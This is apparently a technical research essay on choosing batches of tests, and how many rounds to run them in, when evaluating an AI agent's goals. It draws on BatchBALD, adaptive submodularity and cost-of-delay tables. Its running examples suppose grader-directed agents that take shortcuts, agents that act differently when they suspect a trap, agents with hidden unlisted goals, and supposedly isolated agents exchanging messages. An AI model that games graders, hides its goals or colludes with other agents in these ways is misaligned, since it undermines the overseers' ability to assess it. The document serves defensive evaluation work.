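BatchBALD allows near-repeats, which Ober and colleagues consider a defect. In their toy example, with one input and two classes, the method must choose two points to label. BatchBALD's best choice is x = 1 twice, while their own criterion chooses x = 0 and x = 1. They argue that label noise near x = 1 adds enough to the joint entropy to hide the redundancy. They say BatchBALD does not separate uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty that it could not.

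Their alternative uses the predicted probabilities instead of the outcomes, because more data can in principle determine the probabilities completely. They choose the batch whose probabilities are jointly most uncertain. They assume that the probabilities are normally distributed and that the classes are independent, which reduces this joint uncertainty to the sum over classes of the log determinant of a covariance matrix. They note the connection to determinantal point processes (DPPs).

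The method's better results on CIFAR-10 support using it in practice, but they don't show that noise held BatchBALD back, since BatchBALD also relied on rough estimates of joint probabilities there. The toy example shows that BatchBALD picks the same point twice, but it doesn't show that a classifier would learn less from that batch.

The reply to their argument is that joint information already subtracts every test's noise term, so noise cannot raise a batch's value. Morato and colleagues, writing about labeling costs rather than this criticism, describe the subtraction as leaving only the model's uncertainty. Noise does make a repeat less redundant, as with test C, and BatchBALD correctly accounts for this if each repeat is a fresh measurement.

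Whether repeating a test is worthwhile depends mainly on whether its noise is independent across repeats. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) distinguishes this kind of noise from *persistent* noise, where the same question always gets the same answer. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) note in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* that independent repeats effectively turn a noisy problem into a noise-free one. They also argue that in many applications, repeating a test is impossible or gives an identical result.

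A labeled photograph usually belongs in the persistent category because the label stored in the dataset will not change. Rollouts mostly belong in the other category because, as Anthropic notes in its guidance on agent evaluations, model outputs vary between runs. But if the evaluator turns off the randomness in the model's output and keeps everything else fixed, a repeat may reproduce the same run and add no information.

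How to choose a batch also depends on its purpose. Spreading points out makes sense for training a classifier that must be accurate everywhere, especially when its noise estimates are unreliable. Choosing points by their joint information suits an evaluator deciding between a few explicit hypotheses.

The determinant criterion also cannot rank batches that have at least as many tests as there are hypotheses, because the determinant of their covariance matrix is always zero. In the running example this already happens with three tests, because the pool covers only two distinctions. Ober and colleagues have the same problem when they represent a model by a small sample, and they stabilize the matrix with a statistical correction. This also gives batches with repeated tests a determinant above zero, but the size of the correction does not depend on how noisy the test is.

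A determinant can take noise into account if it is built in explicitly. Let K be the covariance matrix of the predicted probabilities and N a matrix with each test's noise variance on its diagonal. Then

½ log₂ [det(K + N) / det N]

is the joint information that the batch would have if everything followed a normal distribution. Under this formula, a second run keeps 36% of the first run's value for test A and 85% for test C. The true figures are 23% and 84%, so the approximation is poor for reliable tests and good for noisy ones.

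### When several tests share an error

The case for repeating a test depends on runs going wrong independently. Suppose runs A, A′ and A″ all end with the agent doing the work. Each outcome is 19 times as likely from a user-directed agent as from a grader-directed one (0.95 against 0.05). If the errors are independent, the three outcomes together are 19³, or 6,859, times as likely from a user-directed agent.

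But all three tasks might open with the same sentence that makes the agent suspect a trap. A grader-directed agent would then do the work in all three. If every error comes from such a shared cue, the three tests are either all right or all wrong, and the odds are only 19 to 1.

Most real cases probably lie in between. In a simple model, a shared cue sometimes reverses the outcome of all three tests. The remaining errors are independent, and each test taken alone still misleads 5% of the time.

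| Chance of a shared misleading cue | Odds after three agreeing outcomes | Most that any number of copies could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,859 to 1 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 768 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 1% | 87 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 4% | 23 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

A cue with a one in a thousand chance of being present cuts the odds by a factor of nine. Readers can't see this effect in the response profiles, because they are the same in every row of the table.

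Shared errors also invalidate the shortcut for calculating joint information. The shortcut adds up the separate noise terms to get the noise term for the whole batch, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent once the goal is fixed. With a 1% chance of a shared cue, the marginal gain of A′ after A falls from 0.167 bits to 0.120, and with a 4% chance it falls to 0.025. An evaluator who keeps using the independent formula will overestimate how much copies of a test add, and the guarantee for greedy selection no longer holds.

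The evaluator can fix this by adding the shared cause to the table. Each goal hypothesis splits into two columns, one with the cue and one without, for eight columns in the running example. If the chance of a cue is 4%, a user-directed agent does the work in A with probability 0.99 without the cue and 0 with it. Outcomes are independent again within each column. The evaluator then calculates information about the goal alone, averaging over whether the cue is present.

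Averaging is easy with eight columns but harder with continuous quantities, for which *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2025) notes that evaluating a study design takes at least a double integral. A *nuisance parameter* is an unknown that matters only because it affects the data. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) shows that the experiment that gives the most information about the quantity of interest can differ from the one that gives the most information about all the unknowns together.

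With the expanded table, the evaluator can find useful tests that looked worthless before. Suppose test D shows for certain whether the cue is affecting the agent. On its own, D gives no information about the goal, so its score is zero. After A, though, the evaluator can use D to decide whether to accept A's outcome or reverse it, and D's marginal gain is 0.206 bits, eight times that of A′. Top-k selection would never choose D, and an initial filter by score would remove it.

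*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. Nuisance parameters can cause the learner to draw wrong inferences, and avoiding this requires learning about them as well as the target. The analysis assumes that the learner knows how likely each outcome is under each combination of unknowns. Evaluators rarely know this, so the 4% here would be a guess, and it is worth trying several values.

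D also shows how greedy selection can fail. Chen and colleagues study tests that depend on a hidden "root cause", which in turn determines the answer someone wants. For example, a doctor's tests reveal a patient's condition, which determines the treatment to give. Chen and colleagues note that always picking the test with the most information about the answer can do arbitrarily badly, because a set of tests can be worth far more than its members are worth separately. Two tests that each score zero could settle the question together, and a greedy search might never find that pair.

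Their method links every pair of root causes that lead to different answers and picks the test expected to weaken those links the most, after discounting for noise. They tried it on finding which of six economic theories best explains how a person chooses between lotteries, a problem that closely resembles telling goals apart. Each theory came in many versions with different parameters, and there were about 16,000 possible questions. Across 1,000 simulated trials, a method that aimed to reduce uncertainty about the exact version did much worse, presumably because it used questions to tell apart versions of the same theory. An evaluator who tries to identify every combination of goal and cue could waste tests in the same way.

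### Parallel runs with a common environment

The wording of a scenario is only one possible shared cause of errors, since runs launched together usually use the same machines and settings. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents. Microsoft (2026) warns that the same scenario can get different scores on two people's machines. These examples concern measurements of ability, but an agent that runs out of memory while building a program may also fall back on the shortcut in test A. If the whole batch has the same memory limit, several tests could mislead the evaluator at once. Spreading each test's runs over several setups makes such errors closer to independent.

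Agents can also affect each other directly. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If one agent in a batch tells the others that the grader is faulty, their outcomes can agree for a reason unrelated to their goals, and the evaluator should count them as closer to one observation than to many. Choosing a batch therefore includes checking that the runs are separate, because no selection formula can detect this problem from the response profiles.

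### Redundancy on purpose

A *paraphrased control* repeats a test in different words while keeping what it is meant to measure. Under the original four hypotheses it is a near-duplicate, so a selection method that assumes independent errors gives no grounds for choosing it over an exact repeat. Under the shared-cue model, with a 4% chance that the cue lies in the wording, an exact repeat of A adds 0.025 bits. A paraphrase with its own independent chance of a misleading cue adds 0.167 bits, nearly seven times as much.

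Exact repeats are still useful because they measure how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing else changes, which Binois and colleagues call "a pure look at noise". By running each of several wordings a few times, an evaluator can tell whether different results come from the agent's randomness or from the wording. If the agent does the work in all five runs with one wording and in none with another, the wording is driving the result, and the evaluator can't treat either result as evidence of a goal until they know why.

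Repeats can also expose wrong predictions. Suppose the agent does the work in 12 of 20 runs of test A. Bayes' rule gives odds of 19⁴, or 130,321 to 1, that it is user-directed. Yet a user-directed agent with A's profile would do the work 12 times or fewer in only about 3 of every million sets of 20 runs. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given, and here either both answers to the target question are wrong or the table's predictions are.

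Five runs of a test are often enough to suggest that an agent has an unlisted goal. An agent with either listed goal should split its behavior 3 to 2 only about 2% of the time, while an agent with an unlisted goal that does the work half the time would do so 62.5% of the time. Joint information almost entirely leaves out this benefit of repeating a test. After three runs of A, the fourth and fifth together add only 0.036 bits by this measure.

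A test can also be useful when every listed hypothesis predicts the same behavior. Take a coding task with a sound grader and no leftover permissions, where all four kinds of agent should do the work with probability 0.95. Its score is zero, as is its marginal gain in any batch, so optimizing for the listed hypotheses gives no reason to include it. But if the agent refuses or does something else, the evaluator learns that the list is incomplete or that the table is wrong.

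The evaluator can give such tests a value by adding a fifth column, "none of these", with a prior probability of 10% and a 0.5 chance of each outcome in every test. The coding task with the sound grader now scores 0.095 bits, more than the 0.077 bits A″ scored as a third copy of A. If the agent fails to do the work, the probability of "none of these" rises from 10% to 53%. The 10% and 0.5 are arbitrary, and the column detects only goals that produce odd behavior in the tests chosen. An agent whose unlisted goal makes it act like a user–stop agent in every scenario in the pool would still pass as one.

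## Splitting the test budget into rounds

An evaluator who launches every test at once runs some whose results turn out not to matter. For example, a test that shows whether an agent wants a high score from an automatic grader or praise from a human reviewer is useful only if the agent cares about its record. An evaluator who already knows that the agent does what users ask can skip this test, but one who runs a single batch has to decide whether to include it before seeing any results.

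Even the batch with the most joint information has this drawback. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection is relative only to the best batch, and adaptive selection, which spreads the tests over several rounds, can do better than any batch.

### A tree of 64 hypotheses

Suppose 64 equally likely goal hypotheses are the leaves of a binary tree. The top node divides them into two branches of 32, the next two nodes divide those into branches of 16, and so on for six levels, which makes 63 branching nodes. The pool contains one noise-free test for each of these nodes. In each test, the agent does something unusual if its goal is in the node's right-hand branch and behaves normally otherwise. The test separates the two branches below its node but cannot tell apart hypotheses elsewhere in the tree.

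With one round, the evaluator needs all 63 tests to be sure of identifying the goal. If they leave out the test at any node, some hypothesis on its left and another on its right predict the same outcomes on all the other tests.

With two rounds, the evaluator can start with the seven tests in the top three levels, which narrow the goal down to one of eight groups of eight. Another seven tests inside that group identify the goal, for a total of 14. With three rounds, the evaluator runs three tests per round, and each round cuts the number of hypotheses to a quarter. With six rounds, the evaluator runs one test per round, moving down one level of the tree each time.

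| Rounds | Groups separated per round | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

These are the smallest possible totals. Each test splits at most one group of hypotheses in two, so a round of a − 1 tests can sort the remaining hypotheses into at most a groups. The true goal may be in the largest group, which holds at least 1/a of them. To be sure of ending with one hypothesis after r rounds, the evaluator therefore needs

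a₁ × a₂ × … × aᵣ ≥ s,

where s is the number of hypotheses. The total number of tests is (a₁ − 1) + … + (aᵣ − 1). When numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are all equal, so each a should be the r-th root of s. The total is then

r(s^(1/r) − 1).

For 64 hypotheses and two rounds, this is 2 × (8 − 1) = 14. Each a must be a whole number of at least 2, so using more than log₂ s rounds (six here) cannot help.

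The second round saves 49 tests, the third saves five, and the remaining three rounds save three between them.

A single batch also does worse when the test budget is fixed. Six tests run one at a time give all 6 bits of information about the goal. Six tests in one batch can sort the hypotheses into at most seven groups, so they give at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The best batch of six gives 2.75 bits, and the evaluator's best guess afterward is right only 11% of the time.

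A common kind of test leads to the same numbers as the tree. Suppose the hypotheses differ only in how much the agent must stand to gain before it breaks a rule, and the evaluator can test 63 levels of gain. A round of seven evenly spaced levels narrows the threshold to one of eight intervals, and a second round testing the seven levels inside that interval finds it. *Adaptive Submodularity* uses thresholds like these to show how large the benefit of adaptive selection can be. With n levels, an evaluator who follows a list of tests fixed in advance needs at least n/8 tests on average to find the threshold, even if they stop as soon as the answer is clear. For 1,023 levels, that minimum is about 128 tests, while an evaluator who keeps halving the interval needs ten.

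### When one round is enough

In a different pool, waiting for results doesn't help. The same 64 hypotheses are numbered from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary, and each of the pool's six noise-free tests reads a different digit. Every test gives one full bit whatever the others show, so no outcome changes which tests are worth running. Running all six in one round identifies the goal, and running them one at a time would take the same six tests.

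Many pools probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the hypotheses form eight groups of eight. Three tests identify the group, each giving one binary digit of its number. Each group also has three tests that identify the hypothesis within it in the same way, and these always come out normal for hypotheses in other groups. Finding the right hypothesis in one round takes all 27 tests, but two rounds take only six because the evaluator can identify the group first and then run only that group's tests. A third round would not reduce the number further.

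Adaptive selection helps a lot when many tests in the pool are useful only after a particular earlier outcome, and little when every test is useful whatever the earlier results. Before choosing the number of rounds, an evaluator can check the response profiles for tests that separate hypotheses only within one part of the list.

The running example is closer to the pool of digits, because A and B are useful whatever the other shows. Adaptive selection helps only because the evaluator can see when noisy results conflict. Suppose A, B and B′ have already run and the budget allows a fourth test. In a single batch, the best fourth test is A′, which adds 0.167 bits. An evaluator who sees the outcomes first can run B again if B and B′ disagree, which happens 18% of the time, and A′ otherwise. The fourth test then adds 0.232 bits on average, and the chance of naming the right hypothesis rises from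 0.855 to 0.923. A single batch with three runs of B would also reach 0.923, but it would provide less information overall (1.576 bits, compared with 1.688 for the adaptive choice).

### Why the usual limit on adaptivity does not apply

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the tree example. In *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009) study problems in which someone picks a limited number of items and learns what each one contributes only after picking it, such as placing sensors that might fail. They prove that the best adaptive policy achieves at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the expected value of the best choice made in advance. In the tree, six adaptive tests give 6 bits and the best batch of six gives 2.75, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio grows with the size of the tree. With about a million hypotheses, 20 adaptive tests would give 20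 bits and a batch of 20 would give at most 4.4.

The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the items are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one sensor works does not change the probability that another will, so a sensor held in reserve is as likely to work when the adaptive policy uses it as it was at the start.

Tests of an agent's goal all depend on which hypothesis about the goal is true, so one outcome changes what the evaluator expects from the others. A test at the bottom of the tree scores 0.116 bits at the start, because its node has only two of the 64 hypotheses below it. The adaptive evaluator runs it only after five outcomes have led to that node, when it scores a full bit. An evaluator that runs tests in a batch has to choose the test before knowing whether the agent's goal is one of those two hypotheses.

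The theorem also applies only when the number of picks is fixed and the aim is to get as much value as possible. If the aim is to finish a job with as few picks as possible, adaptive selection can be far better, even with independent items. For example, suppose a powerful sensor covers all but one of 100 rooms, with the missed room chosen at random, and every other sensor covers one known room. An adaptive planner needs two sensors, because it can install the powerful one, see which room is missing and cover it. A planner who must order everything in advance needs 100 sensors to be certain of covering every room. With two sensors, however, that planner covers 99.01 rooms on average, compared with 100 for the adaptive planner.

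*Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) shows how quickly extra rounds close this gap for independent items. If the job has a total size of Q, such as 100 rooms, the best plan with r rounds uses at most about Q^(1/r) times as many items as the best adaptive plan, apart from logarithmic factors. Some jobs force a ratio nearly that large. For Q = 100, Q^(1/r) is 100 for one round, 10 for two and 4.6 for three. An evaluator who wants to identify a goal with near certainty is trying to finish a job in this sense, but the tests are not independent.

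### What a few rounds guarantee

In *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021) study tests whose outcomes depend on each other. One of s scenarios is true, and it fixes the outcome of every test. The outcomes count toward a target Q, with diminishing returns. When the goal is to identify the true hypothesis, the count is the number of hypotheses ruled out, and Q is s − 1 because the last one left must be true.

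They prove that for any number of rounds r, an algorithm exists whose expected cost is at most of the order of

s^(1/r) (log s + r log Q)

times the cost of the best fully adaptive plan. For identifying a hypothesis this simplifies to r × s^(1/r) × log s. The phrase "of the order of" hides constant factors, so the formula cannot tell an evaluator with 64 hypotheses how many tests to buy. But it does show the effect of extra rounds, since each one replaces the main factor with a higher root of s. For 10,000 hypotheses, s^(1/r) is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two, 22 with three and 4.6 with six.

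At the start of each round, the algorithm scores every test. The score is the test's expected progress toward the target plus the chance that its outcome will rule out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, all divided by the test's cost. The algorithm adds the test with the highest score to a list, then rescores the rest given the tests already listed. It runs the tests in list order until the number of remaining hypotheses has dropped by a factor of s^(1/r), then starts a new round. With 64 hypotheses and two rounds, each round would therefore aim to cut the number by a factor of eight, as in the tree.

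Ghuge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, however much computing power it has. For every r, there is a problem in which any plan with r rounds needs at least of the order of s^(1/r)/(r² log s) times as many tests as the best adaptive plan. The problem resembles the pool with eight groups of eight, but has more levels. At each level, a few tests reveal the digits that identify the right branch on the next level. With r + 1 rounds, the evaluator can follow these branches using few tests, but with only r, it has to test many branches without knowing which is right. The evaluator therefore cannot assume that four rounds will do nearly as well as five.

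#### Lists and sets

These guarantees assume an unusual definition of a round. In the *list* version, the evaluator fixes the order of the tests in advance but runs them one at a time and can stop at any point. In the *set* version, the evaluator launches a fixed group of tests together, and all of them count toward the test budget. Parallel agent evaluations use the set version, but Ghuge and colleagues prove their main results for the list version.

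A plan that must never fail has to launch every remaining test in its last round because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out for independent items, any smaller group may fail to finish the job. Accepting a small chance of failure, η, removes this requirement. Ghuge and colleagues turn each list into a set by launching tests from the top of the list until their total cost reaches r/η times the list's expected cost, where r is the number of rounds. With two rounds and a 10% chance of failure, the limit is 20 times the expected cost.

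They also give a conversion that uses more rounds but less testing. With 4r set rounds, the amount of testing is on the order of s^(1/r) log(sQ) times the adaptive optimum, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as r grows. The tree needs neither conversion, because its tests have no noise and the evaluator knows in advance how many each round requires.

The theorem is harder to apply when tests are noisy, because the evaluator would have to treat every combination of goal and random errors as a separate scenario, which would make s enormous.

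#### Experiments with up to 13 rounds

Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithm on WISER, a dataset of 415 chemicals and 79 symptoms. The task is to identify the chemical a patient was exposed to by checking as few symptoms as possible. Some entries are unknown, so they filled them in at random, ten different times, and removed chemicals whose entries had become identical. In one version every check cost the same, and in another the costs were 1, 4, 7 or 10 units, drawn at random with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

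When all checks cost the same, no method can average fewer than log₂ 415, or about 8.7, checks. The algorithm came very close to that limit with only three rounds. When costs varied, most of the improvement came within four rounds.

The experiments also used 10,000 artificial hypotheses and 100 yes/no tests. Each hypothesis gave a positive result on each test with probability 0.2 in some datasets and 0.5 in others. The theoretical limit for these datasets is 13.3 tests. Costs fell as rounds were added, up to about six, and then leveled off. Across the experiments, six rounds did about as well as full adaptivity, and costs were typically within 50% of the theoretical limit. In a separate experiment with independent items drawn from two social networks, the cost fell by about 8% over six or seven rounds.

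These results are encouraging, but the artificial data make it easy to do well with few rounds. When each hypothesis answers each test at random, with probability 0.5 for each answer, almost any test splits any group of hypotheses roughly in half, as reading a digit does. After a single batch of 20 such tests, a second hypothesis would still match the results only about 1% of the time. Filling in unknown symptoms at random may have made the chemical data easier in the same way. The algorithm also used ordered lists of tests, so it could stop partway through a round. An evaluator who launches whole sets would use more tests. None of the experiments resembles the tree, where one round takes ten times as many tests as six rounds.

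#### Guarantees for larger budgets

*Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization* (Chen and Krause, 2013) proves that a greedy strategy for choosing batches is competitive with the best batch policy. In some cases, choosing in batches takes only slightly more items than choosing one at a time. These results require *adaptive submodularity*, the condition that an item's expected gain never rises as outcomes come in.

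Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, use the same condition and compare batches with the best fully sequential policy that picks k of n items. They show that on the order of log n × log k rounds are enough to get almost 63% of that policy's value. If the number of rounds grows more slowly than log n, no policy can guarantee any constant share of it. In the worst case, the loss from using fixed-size batches grows almost in proportion to the batch size.

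The total probability of the hypotheses ruled out satisfies their condition when tests are noise-free. Information in bits does not satisfy it, as the bottom tests in the tree show. Measured by the probability ruled out, a bottom test's expected contribution falls from 3.1% at the start to 1.6% once earlier outcomes have led to its node.

But a batch can score well on this measure and still be of little use to an evaluator. In the tree, the best batch of six tests rules out 84% of the probability on average, and six adaptive tests rule out 98%, so the batch gets 86% of the adaptive value. However, the batch has only an 11% chance of identifying the right goal, while the adaptive tests always identify it.

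The theorem also helps little when the budget is small. For the 63 tests in the tree and a budget of six, log₂ n × log₂ k is about 15 rounds, which is more than the number of tests to run. With 10,000 tests and a budget of 1,000, it is about 130 rounds, far fewer than the 1,000 needed to run the tests one at a time, though the exact number depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

### Putting a price on delay

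An evaluator can choose the number of rounds by comparing the price of tests with the price of waiting. If a run costs c dollars, a round lasts h hours, and each hour of delay costs d dollars, then

total cost = c × number of runs + d × h × number of rounds.

The hours should include the time to read the results and prepare the next round. The table gives total costs in dollars for the three pools of 64 hypotheses, assuming that a run costs $2, a round takes 4 hours and an hour of delay costs $5, so each round adds $20 in delay costs.

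| Pool | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 146 (63 runs) | 68 (14 runs) | 78 (9 runs) | 132 (6 runs) |
| Eight groups of eight | 74 (27 runs) | 52 (6 runs) | 72 (6 runs) | 132 (6 runs) |
| Six digits | 32 (6 runs) | 52 (6 runs) | 72 (6 runs) | 132 (6 runs) |

Two rounds cost the least for the tree. The second round saves 49 runs, worth 98 dollars, and adds 20 dollars in delay costs. The third saves only five runs, worth 10 dollars, and adds another 20 dollars in delay costs.

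The best number of rounds depends on the prices of delay and runs. One round would be cheaper than two if an hour of delay cost more than $24.50, and three would be cheaper than two if it cost less than $2.50. If delay cost $5 an hour but each run cost more than $20, as long agent tasks easily can, all six rounds would be worthwhile in the tree. For the pool of digits, one round is best whatever the prices.

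Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, ask a similar question about how much a single look at interim results is worth. They mention the cost and delay of prompting a language model as a reason to limit such looks. In their problem, someone packs items of known value but random size into a limited space. In the version they focus on, overfilling the space forfeits everything. A single look at the space left can multiply the best achievable value by up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, and some cases reach that factor.

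Packing resembles running rollouts of unpredictable length on a fixed computing budget. But the item sizes are independent, so the figure applies to tracking how much of the budget is used, not to learning about a goal. One look also isn't always enough, because fully adaptive packing can still be at least 1.18 times better than packing with one look.

### Stopping early when tests are noisy

Rounds can also save money on a single question. In test C, the agent acts against its goal in 30% of runs. If errors are independent, the majority outcome of 19 simultaneous runs is wrong 3.3% of the time. The evaluator could instead do one run at a time and stop as soon as one outcome leads by four, when the odds in its favor are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A compromise is to launch four runs at a time and check the lead after each batch.

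| Plan | Average runs | Average rounds | Wrong verdicts | Cost at 2 dollars a run | Cost at 20 dollars a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 runs at once | 19 | 1 | 3.3% | 58 | 400 |
| Batches of four | 10.6 | 2.6 | 2.7% | 74 | 264 |
| One at a time | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.3% | 206 | 374 |

Testing in batches of four takes slightly more runs than testing one at a time, but less than a third of the rounds. When runs are cheap, launching all 19 at once is still best.

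### Runs that finish at different times

The theorems about rounds assume that every test in a round ends before the next round begins. But agent rollouts vary widely in length, so waiting for the slowest one leaves machines idle. An evaluator can instead start a new test whenever one finishes.

The replacement should be the test with the largest marginal gain, given the outcomes already seen and the tests still running. To find it, the evaluator updates the hypothesis probabilities with the finished outcomes, enters the running tests in the working table as the batch so far, and takes one more step of conditional greedy selection. This averages over all possible outcomes of the running tests.

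An evaluator that ignores running tests when choosing the next one repeats the mistake of top-k selection. Suppose three machines are running A, B and B′, and A finishes first. If the evaluator considers only its updated beliefs, another run of B looks best, with an expected gain of 0.531 bits, compared with 0.167 for A′. But B and B′ are already testing the stopping question. Once the evaluator accounts for them, another run of B is expected to add only 0.120 bits, so A′ is the better choice. Waiting for B and B′ to finish would raise the expected gain of the next test to 0.232 bits, as calculated earlier, so the evaluator has to decide whether the extra 0.066 bits is worth leaving a machine idle.

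Early results can also mislead because the time a run takes may depend on its outcome. Suppose that in test C the shortcut takes one hour and doing the work takes four. A user-directed agent starts ten runs and, as it does on average, takes the shortcut in three. If the evaluator counts only the three results available after an hour, the odds are 12.7 to 1 that the agent is grader-directed. But the seven runs still going must be doing the work, and counting them turns the odds to about 30 to 1 in favor of a user-directed agent. An evaluator who uses early results therefore needs to estimate how long each outcome takes, or else wait until the whole group has finished. Dropping runs that hit a time limit could cause the same problem by removing mostly one kind of outcome.

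Differences in test length can also help, since the evaluator can cancel tests that no longer matter. If all 63 tests in the tree start at once and the top one finishes first, its outcome makes the 31 tests in one branch useless, and canceling them saves the computing they had left. This saves more when the tests near the top are short, so it makes sense to launch the top tests first.

### Letting the batches grow

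A small first round limits how many tests are wasted if the table of response profiles is wrong. The two-round plan for the tree opens with seven tests, which have 128 possible patterns of outcomes. Only eight of these patterns fit any of the 64 hypotheses. If the agent produces one of the other 120, the evaluator learns that the list of hypotheses or the predictions are wrong before running the remaining tests.

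Growing batches are also useful when the evaluator does not know how many runs a question will take, for example because the test's noise has not been measured. One simple schedule doubles the batch each round, launching 1, 2, 4, 8 runs and so on until the evidence is strong enough. If N runs would have been enough, this schedule uses fewer than 2N, in about log₂ N rounds. For a question that needs 1,000 runs, it takes 1,023 runs in ten rounds, while batches of four would take 250 rounds. For one that needs nine, it takes 15 runs in four rounds, while batches of four would take 12 runs in three. Doubling therefore makes sense when N could be anywhere from a handful to thousands, and fixed batches are better when the evaluator already has a rough estimate.

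## Measuring what batch-aware selection saves

To measure what batch-aware selection saves, the evaluator compares it with another way of choosing tests. The evaluator sets a target, such as 95% confidence in one goal hypothesis, and works out how many runs, how many rounds and how much money each method needs on average to reach it. The saving is the difference between the two.

Comparing batch-aware selection with different baselines shows different things. Random choice needs no response profiles, so beating it shows that the profiles are useful. Top-k selection uses the profiles but ignores overlap between tests, so beating it shows what the joint calculation adds. One-at-a-time selection usually needs the fewest runs, so a batch can normally beat it only by finishing sooner.

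The evaluator should also record how often the favored hypothesis is true. Otherwise, a rule that quickly becomes confident in the wrong goal would look efficient.

### Forty tests for four questions

Suppose 16 equally likely goal hypotheses differ in their answers to four yes/no questions, and the pool has ten near-duplicate tests for each question. Each test gives the wrong answer in 0.7%, 0.8%, 0.9% or 1% of runs, depending on the question. The evaluator launches up to eight tests at a time and stops at 95% confidence.

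Top-k selection fills its first batch with eight tests of the question that has the cleanest tests. Those runs settle the question, so when the evaluator rescores the pool, the two remaining tests of it are worth almost nothing and the next batch goes entirely to another question. The evaluator needs 32 runs in four rounds. One answer is still a guess until the last round, so confidence cannot exceed 50% before then.

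Joint selection picks one test of each question. After these four runs, the evaluator's confidence is 0.993 × 0.992 × 0.991 × 0.990, or 96.6%, regardless of the outcomes. The table uses the earlier prices of $2 per run and $20 per round.

| Selection rule | Average runs | Average rounds | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint selection | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| Random, eight at a time | 10.6 | 1.3 | 48 |
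| One at a time | 4 | 4 | 88 |
| Top-k, eight at a time | 32 | 4 | 144 |

Joint selection saves 28 runs and $116 compared with top-k selection, but only about seven runs and $20 compared with random choice, because a random batch of eight already covers all four questions 71% of the time. Reporting only the top-k comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

The 32 runs are also a worst case, because they depend on the ranking keeping the ten copies of each question together. If the evaluator had estimated each error rate from 50 runs, the measurement errors would be much larger than the differences between the questions. These errors would shuffle the ranking of the 40 tests, and top-k selection would do about as well as random choice.

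Measuring the table of predictions also takes runs. With 40 tests, 16 hypotheses and 50 runs per entry, it takes 32,000 runs, far more than the 28 it would save. The table can still be worthwhile if the evaluator reuses it for many agents or fills it in by reasoning. In this example, the evaluator would only need to know which question each test addresses.

### When the saving shrinks

Joint selection needs four runs in one round no matter how many copies are in the pool, while top-k selection needs more runs as the number of copies grows. This ignores the rare cases in which copies disagree.

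| Copies per question | Top-k runs | Top-k rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 or more | 32 | 4 |

Seven copies leave one place in each batch for another question, but eight fill the batch, and the number of runs doubles. When each question has only one test, no tests can overlap, so batch-aware selection saves nothing.

Batch size has a similar effect. With ten copies per question, top-k selection uses about 4b runs for batches of b tests, up to b = 10. At b = 1, top-k and joint selection make the same choices. A batch of 31 must include at least one test of every question, so one round is enough, but the evaluator still runs 27 more tests than necessary. If every test in the pool measures the same distinction, all batches of eight are about equally good, and the evaluator can save only by launching fewer runs.

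The saving shrinks gradually as noise increases. In a batch of eight tests, top-k selection puts all eight on one question, while joint selection puts two on each of four questions. The table gives the joint information of both batches when every test has the same chance of giving a misleading result.

| Chance of a misleading outcome | Eight tests of one question (bits) | Two tests of each question (bits) | Ratio |
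|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 3.91 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.84 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 45% | 0.056 | 0.058 | 1.03 |

Very noisy tests keep most of their value when repeated, so at 45% concentrating the batch wastes almost nothing.

Bad predictions are more dangerous, because joint selection saves runs by relying on the table's predictions. Suppose one scenario in ten doesn't work as predicted, and in those scenarios the agent shows either behavior with probability one half, whatever its goal. The evaluator with four runs still reports 96.6% confidence but names the right hypothesis only 79% of the time. Top-k selection, with eight runs per question, is right 99.9% of the time because the working tests outweigh the broken ones. Testing each question three times in a batch brings joint selection back to 96% accuracy. This takes 12 runs, which is 20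 fewer than top-k selection, compared with 28 fewer before.

### Simulating the saving beforehand

Real pools are less tidy than this one, so an evaluator would normally estimate the saving by simulation. The simulation needs only the response profiles and the current probabilities of the hypotheses.

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and treat it as the truth.
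2. For every test in the pool, draw outcomes from that hypothesis's column and store them, with a few extra in case a rule repeats a test.
3. Apply a selection rule to choose a batch. The rule may use the table but not the drawn hypothesis.
4. Look up the stored outcomes of the chosen tests and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one hypothesis reaches 95% or the budget runs out. Record the runs, the rounds, the cost, the final probabilities and whether the favored hypothesis is the drawn one.
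6. Do the same for every other rule with the same stored outcomes, then start again from step 1.

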